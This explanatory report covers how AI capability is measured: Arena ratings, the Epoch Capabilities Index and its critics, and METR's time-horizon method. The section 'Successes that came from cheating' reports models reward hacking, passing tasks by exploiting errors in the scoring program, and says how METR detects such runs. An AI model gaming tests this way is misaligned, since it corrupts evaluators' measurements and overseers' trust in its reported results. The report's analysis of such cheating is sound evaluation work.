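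Smaller contests produce wider confidence intervals. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports November 2026 results for AA-3D, a set of 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,271 points (95 percent confidence interval 1,246 to 1,297), followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,204 (1,176 to 1,232) and Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,202. Fable's lead over Sonnet is probably real and means Fable should win about 60 percent of their matchups. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus is far too small to show a real difference.

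### How easy prompts hide a gap

A rating gap depends on the prompts as well as the models. Suppose both models' answers are good enough on 80 percent of prompts, so that voters choose between them at random, and that the better model wins 90 percent of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

That is a lead of 56 Elo points, while the lead on the hard prompts alone would be 382. The lead on the mixed prompts would still be 56 if voters called a tie on the easy prompts and each tie counted as half a win for both models. An evaluator would need about 300 votes on the mixed prompts to detect the difference, but only about ten on the hard ones.

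Gostev points out that voting has no fixed top score, unlike a benchmark that models have fully solved. But easy prompts can still limit a model's lead. In this example, a model that won every hard prompt would win only 60 percent overall, which gives it a rating lead of 70 points.

Users of recent models describe this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Arena's past ratings also fit the pattern. OpenAI's top model in early 2023 was rated 1,322, so the March 2026 leader should beat it only 74 percent of the time, despite three years of progress. A rate that low can still reflect a large improvement, because if voters had no preference on half of the prompts, the newer model would have to win 98 percent of the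 others to reach 74 percent overall.

### What Arena's voters still reject

A vote for the better of two answers doesn't show that either is good, so Arena also lets users mark both as bad. Gostev found that when both models were among the top 25, users did this about 17 to 20 percent of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12 percent after OpenAI's o1, and about 9 percent in his latest data. A typical model must give bad answers at least that often. Its rate would be 9 percent if the two models always failed on the same prompts, and 30 percent if their failures were unrelated (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

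Progress has been uneven across subjects. Voters used to reject both answers in mathematics 25 to 27 percent of the time, and that rate has fallen a great deal, while creative writing has improved less. In about 40,000 prompts that Arena classifies as expert work, Gostev found that rejections fell sharply in quantitative subjects but less in medicine, finance and law. In expert software work, they fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Users may be asking for harder things than they did two years ago, in which case these figures understate the improvement.

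Computer games are one of the remaining weak points. Gostev found that models could build something recognisable as a game, but its rules were incoherent or dull. He knows of no good benchmark that detects this.

He has also written BullshitBench, a test of about 155 nonsensical questions. One question is how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to its indentation style, and how much to the length of its variable names. A model should say that the question has no meaningful answer. The latest Claude models usually did, but the GPT and Gemini models he tested tried to answer as if the questions made sense about half the time, and newer releases from OpenAI and Google were not reliably better. More reasoning sometimes made the results worse. GPT-5.4 would briefly express doubt about a question and then spend many paragraphs trying to solve it. User votes may not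 reveal this weakness, because a user who doesn't realise that a question is nonsense may well prefer the fuller answer.

### When voters cannot judge the answer

People often ask about subjects they don't know well. Suppose an expert prefers the new model's answer 80 percent of the time, but ordinary voters pick the expert's choice only 60 percent of the time. The new model then wins 56 percent of the votes (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), and its lead shrinks from 241 Elo points to 42.

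Random mistakes like these make a gap look smaller but don't reverse it, whereas a shared taste for long or confident answers could. Developers can also train their models to suit such tastes. The Arena ratings that Stanford HAI used include a correction for style. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can gain an advantage by testing variants of a model privately. They found that training on Arena-style data improved results on tests derived from Arena, so part of a high rating may reflect adaptation to the site.

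GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the professional in 74.1 percent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so converting it into an Elo lead requires knowing how many there were.

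Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a language model to judge new models' work on GDPval's tasks, and calls this version GDPval-AA. In its test of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system switched to the older Opus 4.8 on 2 percent of the tasks, so the score does not reflect Fable 5 alone.

The choice of occupations matters as much as the choice of judges. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval selects fields by their share of the economy, when the strongest models will have most of their effect in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology. They have a point when the aim is to compare two leading models, because both may be good enough at much ordinary office work to hide a gap between them, as happens with easy prompts on Arena.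 GDPval's wider selection is better for measuring how much ordinary office work a model can do.

Models do much worse on some other kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and 3D design, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, versus 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but failed only about 8 percent less often.

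A model can also beat its rivals and still not be good enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their workplace, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors to those two models and four other models, and none met the standard for an employee.

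### Linking an old test to a new one

Benchmarks don't need a judge for every pair of answers, but few of them suit both old models and new ones. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one can connect the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, does this with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task. To find how far a model is above or below a benchmark, an evaluator runs the formula backwards:

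C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

In an example with three models, α is 1 on both tests. Model A scored 95 percent on the old test. Model B scored 99 percent on the old test and 10 percent on the new one. Model C took only the new test and scored 40 percent.

- From A to B, the capability gain is ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.95/0.05) = 4.60 − 2.94 = 1.65 units, after rounding.
- From B to C, it is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −0.41 + 2.20 = 1.79 units.

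A gain of 4 percentage points on the old test and a gain of 30 points on the new one are therefore similar improvements. The calculation also puts C 3.44 units ahead of A, though they have no test in common.

A single link like this is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If B's true score on the old test were 98 percent instead of 99, the first step would shrink from 1.65 units to 0.95. If α were 2 on the new test, the second step would be 0.90 units instead of 1.79. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping results, and requires at least four benchmarks for each model. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

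### Where the index puts recent models

Epoch AI published these estimates for successive Anthropic models from data it accessed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 145.2–148.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 5.0 |
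| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 3.9 |

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, it would rise 2.1 points in the eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the actual gain of 3.0 points was only a little more than usual. Opus 4.5 also wasn't the best model of that November by this measure, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, scored 153.1 points. The step to Opus 4.6 was larger, and it is the only one in the table where the neighbouring intervals don't overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal, but a gain of one point is hard to distinguish from no gain. The 11.6-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 is much clearer.

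By late 2026 the best score had reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page. GPT-5.1 had ranked first of 146 models when it came out, but by then it ranked 70th of 247.

The estimates change as new results arrive, even for models that haven't changed. In data that ended in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Claude Fable 5.1's score was 164 when GPT-6 Astra came out, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. A lead of one or two points may therefore not last.

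The order also depends on the subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software version, it trailed Fable 5.1, 164 to 167.

Scores are least certain for the strongest models, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. Anthropic had this problem when it calculated its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the calculation, progress appeared to have sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model Anthropic took as the turning point.

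### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026 that none of these scales can measure the size of an improvement. He accepts that they usually put models in roughly the right order. But saying that one generation improved more than another, or that progress is speeding up, requires an *interval scale*, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius.

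Part of his argument concerns the curve. The ECI's formula converts scores into units of capability with the logistic curve, which is a convention, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results as well. The choice can matter a great deal near the ends of the scale. These are the two steps from the earlier example, recalculated with four curves that statisticians use:

| Assumed curve | Old test, 95% to 99% | New test, 10% to 40% | Second step ÷ first |
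|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.1 |
| Normal | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Complementary log-log (slow start, quick finish) | 0.43 | 1.58 | 3.7 |
| Log-log (quick start, slow finish) | 1.63 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

The units differ between rows, so only the last column can be compared between them. Every curve shows two improvements, but which was larger depends on the curve.

Lewis thinks the curve is a fairly minor problem in practice and the choice of benchmarks is a bigger one. People write benchmarks to separate the models of their time. If new benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than old ones, a small gain in ability will produce a large gain in score. The slope α is supposed to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape. Without that assumption, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances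 between them.

He applies this to an apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models were strongest. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The index may therefore have started to give more weight to what the new models did best, which would make steady progress look faster. He considers the evidence for this far from conclusive.

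Even a perfect scale for answering questions would not necessarily measure how much better one model is than another. If every question had the same slope, each unit of ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, just as each Elo point multiplies the odds of winning. In chess, the odds of winning are nearly what people mean by being good at the game. But a model that wins 999 of 1,000 coding contests against another isn't obviously 999 times as good at programming, because its opponent may lose each time by a small margin.

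Lewis makes similar objections to two measures with natural units. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, is measured in minutes. He gives 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, the ten weeks between those models would have brought more progress than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons, and on METR's tasks each extra 6 percentage points in score does correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon.

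Time horizons also rose faster after 2024, but Lewis doubts that this independently confirms the acceleration in the ECI. METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. He argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, so steady progress would have looked like an acceleration as the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

The other measure is prediction loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which researchers can measure precisely but which correlates only weakly with intelligence. Halving a model's prediction error need not double its usefulness, just as someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. He thinks economic measures are the least bad. The amount people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though it may not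 show how much more capable the model is.

### What the index can still predict

The best reply is that a step on the index has a practical meaning even if it doesn't measure a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. Evaluators can therefore use a model's index value to predict its scores on benchmarks it hasn't been run on, and then check those predictions. But Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis's objection is strong against that claim. Accurate predictions don't answer it, because stretching the scale in any way would leave the predicted scores unchanged if the curves were stretched to match.

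The choice of curve also matters less when both models score in the middle of a test's range. For steps from 30 to 50 percent and from 50 to 70 percent, the ratio of the second step to the first is between 0.8 and 1.2 across the four curves, instead of between 0.6 and 3.7. Comparisons between neighbouring models are therefore fairly safe if both score in the middle range on several benchmarks. This doesn't help with the strongest models, which have few such benchmarks, or with a drift in the subjects that benchmarks cover.

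Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for the acceleration in four measures and found it clearly in several. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, showed none. Lewis notes that WeirdML has a relatively gentle slope, as his explanation would predict. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Something probably did change in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but the size of the change is much less certain.

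Human results can supply fixed points that don't depend on new models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and places groups of people on each. It found that models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge, and that around summer 2026 they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in work as agents. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These comparisons are more informative than a score alone, but they don't make the distances between groups equal. Four of the analysis's ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the projected dates for overtaking people by months or years.

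### Which claims about a leap survive

The claim that Opus 4.5 is better than Sonnet 4.5 still holds, because it concerns only their order. Opus 4.5 ranks higher on the index and on most of the benchmarks, though the two models' intervals on the index overlap slightly. When two models are closer, as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are, such a claim has to specify the subject in which one is better.

A large gain on a particular test is also meaningful without a common scale. Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark contains its hardest mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on tier 4 and that Fable 5, released less than seven months later, scored 88 percent on a revised version. That is a large change on those problems whichever curve is chosen, although it doesn't show how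 much better Fable 5 is at anything else.

Some comparisons of step size also hold whichever curve is used. The step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5 must be larger than the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, because the first includes the second. It is less certain that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than Opus 4.5. The two steps are adjacent on the scale, so a different curve would probably not change their sizes much, but they differ by only two points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in each score.

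Claims that a model is "twice as capable" or "an order of magnitude better" are not valid as statements about general ability, but they can be true of something countable, such as the number of errors in a program or the time needed to finish it.

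## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can finish

Arena ratings and the Epoch index use arbitrary units, so a three-point gap means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR expresses ability in minutes and hours. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert needs to finish the task. Lewis's objection applies here too, but most people can picture a two-hour programming job and question how METR arrived at the figure.

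### Timing people, then running the model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, so if three people finished in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task, and that 29 percent of the tasks use an expert's estimate in place of a valid measured time.

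METR then gives the model a scaffold and tests it on a small practice set to find failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. After that, the model makes six independent attempts at each task in a separate, larger set, and a program scores the results. METR says the process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software breaks and people have to check suspicious successes.

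Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1−p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. This is the curve from item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

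Suppose β is 0.6 and the model's 50 percent horizon is two hours. The model should then succeed at 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only 24 minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Alderson's guess that an agent could run five times as long before failing was about the agent's own running time, which the horizon doesn't measure.

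Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By that standard, when GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, it did a very short task many times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

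METR times people who don't know the project. A programmer who has worked on the code for years might need far less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

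A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The gap that short trials missed

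METR added Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025, sixteen days before Willison called that November's models an inflection point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists the original time-horizon estimates as 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 2.4 times as long, although Willison and Alderson could not at first tell the two models apart.

A curve with β = 0.6 for both models shows how short jobs can hide such a gap. The last column uses the earlier formula for the number of trials, with the same risks of error:

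| Time the task takes a person | Sonnet 4.5 succeeds | Opus 4.5 succeeds | Different tasks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 97% | 720 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 68% | 120 |
| 8 hours | 23% | 39% | 130 |

The slope is an assumption, but any plausible value gives the same pattern. Even with tasks of the best length, an evaluator needs more of them than most users would set in a year.

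The estimates are imprecise. METR's interval for Sonnet 4.5 runs from 59 to 252 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.5 from 110 to 1,268 minutes. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* concluded from the Opus 4.5 range that "there simply isn't enough data for reliable conclusions". That is a fair description of the model's absolute horizon but too harsh for the comparison with Sonnet 4.5, because the intervals include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise both models' horizons, so the ratio between them is less uncertain than the intervals suggest.

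The ratio still changed when METR ran the same tasks on different software, switching from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. On Inspect, Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 270, a ratio of 1.6. METR found no statistically significant difference between the two systems in either model's average score, so chance variation between runs may explain the change.

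METR's January 2026 analysis found that horizons had been doubling about every 89 days since the start of 2024. At that rate, the horizon should have grown by a factor of about 1.5 in the eight weeks between the two releases. The Inspect figures put Opus 4.5 roughly on that trend, and the original figures put it well above. Both sets put it ahead of the earlier model while many programmers were still undecided.

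### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. A likely reason is the amount of expert time required. Having four people each do an eight-hour task takes 32 hours, so doing the same for all 31 would take about 1,000 hours, even if no task took longer than eight.

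The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old set to 2.3 times with the new one. The new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

Changes to the task set also altered the results for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 therefore shortened from 165 to 131 days, although no model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that this is hard to avoid without a strict rule for selecting tasks. Someone who wants to show that progress has sped up should therefore compare models on the same version of the set.

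By March, small choices in the analysis were visibly changing the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in its earlier use of regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. The newest models were now solving most of the tasks, so the data constrained their estimates less and the choice of method affected them more.

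Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task set in May 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five tasks in the set were that long. If those five tasks alone determined the horizon, and β were 0.6, solving three of them instead of two would multiply the result by about 2.5. METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could tell that Mythos Preview was a strong model, but could not have distinguished it from a successor with twice the horizon.

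### Successes that came from cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on the final scores. When METR revised its tasks in January, it changed or removed some that were easy to cheat at.

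Cheating matters more when there are fewer long tasks. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 31 longest tasks honestly and cheats on four others. Counting those four as successes would raise its success rate from 39 to 52 percent. If β were 0.6 and only these tasks determined the model's horizon, the horizon would be about 1.8 times as long, which is a bigger difference than the one between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on Inspect.

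Counting every such run as a failure isn't entirely fair either, because the model might have solved the task as intended if it hadn't found the shortcut. For a close comparison, it is better to remove the shortcut from the task and run both models again. If that is impossible, an evaluator can calculate both horizons twice, counting the disputed runs first as successes and then as failures, and see whether the order of the models changes.

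### If the human times are wrong

METR's analysis treats the human completion time for each task as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

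METR averages only the times of successful human attempts, which makes a task look quicker than it is if many people gave up on it. A model that solves such a task then gets credit for a shorter task than it should. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. This is largely because an error that halves every human time also halves every horizon, so the ratio between any two models stays correct. A user who only wants to compare Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 can therefore worry less about errors in the human times than one who wants to know what Opus 4.5 can do in a working day.

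An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check this. Suppose models progressed from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks, which is four doublings, but an ordinary professional would have needed 32 hours for the longer tasks. The models would then have made five doublings in the same period, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter.

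### When twenty minutes is no harder than five

The time a task takes people is a useful measure here only if longer tasks are harder for models, and between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Nguyen and Fithian therefore argue that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models. They tested the curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. On average, it did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's original intervals.

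This weakens claims about how fast models improved around the time of GPT-4, when horizons were passing through the flat range. It matters little for Opus 4.5 and its successors, because the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own flexible curve did. METR's straight-line method uses a model's results on every task, so its horizons may measure general ability on the task set, expressed in minutes. This supports using the horizons to decide which of two models is better, but makes it harder to take the minutes literally.

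They warn that there may be another flat range. The roughly straight relationship holds for tasks of up to about a day, but it may not continue for tasks of a week. If difficulty levels off again somewhere above a day, a small improvement could carry a model from a one-day to a three-day horizon very quickly.

The relationship between human time and model success also varies by subject. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though with very different horizons. On video-understanding tasks, however, human time was a poor guide to which tasks models would solve. A critic writing on Transformer doubts that the other fields count as independent support, because many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and the leading developers tune their models for all of these tests.

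### Would 95 percent reliability remove the ceiling?

Mythos Preview was too strong for METR's tasks only when its time horizon was measured at a 50 percent success rate. Its horizon at 95 percent would be much shorter, and the set has plenty of short tasks, so an evaluator could keep comparing models with the existing tasks. The result would also be closer to what users want, since few people would delegate a job that has an even chance of failing.

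How much shorter the horizon becomes depends on the curve. Besides METR's, one candidate assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, as Ord originally proposed. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the two curves give:

| Success rate | METR's curve, with β = 0.6 | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 14 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 71 minutes |
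| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

Ordinary data can support either kind of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two fits agreed closely on the ranking of the models and gave horizons of similar size. They disagree more at high success rates, where there are few failures to fit.

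METR says it does not report a 99 percent horizon partly because doing so would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If errors make 2 percent of tasks impossible, even a perfect model cannot reach 99 percent. The problem is smaller at 95 percent, but the faulty tasks would still account for two of the five failures allowed in every hundred attempts.

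METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which are very similar to each other. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) acknowledges that the 80 percent horizon isn't fully independent of the 50 percent one, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers has to fit both easy and hard tasks. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80 percent horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at anything. METR describes the 80 percent figure as "kind of an afterthought". *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that these figures are wrong by a factor of about ten.

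A 95 percent horizon would therefore avoid the ceiling but measure models less well than one might hope. In the example, METR's curve puts this horizon at about half an hour, just above the range where the time a task takes a human is a poor indicator of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's alternative is easier to interpret. They plot each model's chance of success at several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, so a reader can see at which lengths a new model has improved.

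*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against measuring horizons at any fixed success rate, because this probably understates progress towards human ability. It compares models with people instead. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model that solves 40 percent of very long tasks might already be doing better than they do. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years, and the post notes that its estimates depend heavily on the quality of the human results.

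### Tasks that take a working week

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The paper followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up research at the company.

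The new set includes much longer tasks than the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This rate fits the earlier estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Growth from 16 hours to 40 should take about 4.8 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out about five months apart. This is only a rough check, because METR gave 16 hours as a minimum and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

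Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Timing four people on a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours, so it would have been impractical for METR to do this for many such tasks. If the experts' estimates are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. If they underestimate week-long jobs by more than one-day jobs, the real horizons have grown faster than METR reports. If they overestimate week-long jobs by more, the real horizons have grown more slowly.

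Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but models released close together are still hard to tell apart. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model released two months after its predecessor should have a horizon about 1.5 times as long. With β = 0.6, an evaluator would need about 560 different tasks to detect that difference reliably, all close to the length that best distinguishes the two models.

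The doubling time describes models that already exist. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's earlier data and found that they matched that data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A steady trend up to GPT-6 Astra is therefore poor evidence about what its successor will do, and it can't replace testing that model.

### Work that needs judgement

Before its November update, METR used only tasks that a program could score. Developers can use the same kind of automatic scoring to train their models, by rewarding correct answers, so progress may be faster on such tasks than on others. The update added tasks where success is a matter of judgement.

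METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says the staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, however, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The newest model apparently came close to producing a design that METR would use.

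The change in that rating is more useful for comparing generations than the fact that no model produced a usable design. If METR had recorded only whether it would use a design, every model would have failed, and the year's progress would not have shown. But the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no units, and the ratings come from METR's own staff judging work in their own field.

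In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *TASTE*, a 2026 test by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures a similar kind of judgement. The model has to choose the better of two proposals for safety research, and newer models chose correctly about as often as they would by guessing.

METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work.

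### The same models inside OpenAI and Google

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on jobs its own employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's published figures on internal work with horizons on METR's scale. At an 80 percent success rate, he estimated the horizon for internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. The estimates on METR's scale were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

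Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch index into those longer horizons rather than taking them from METR's own tests, and he used the success rate at which METR's figures are least secure. The human times may also not be comparable, because an employee who knows a project well can do in minutes what takes a stranger an hour. That would shorten the internal horizons even if the models were equally capable. Still, the gap is a factor of more than 30, far larger than the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human times, so messier work and tests that are easier to prepare for probably explain some of the gap.

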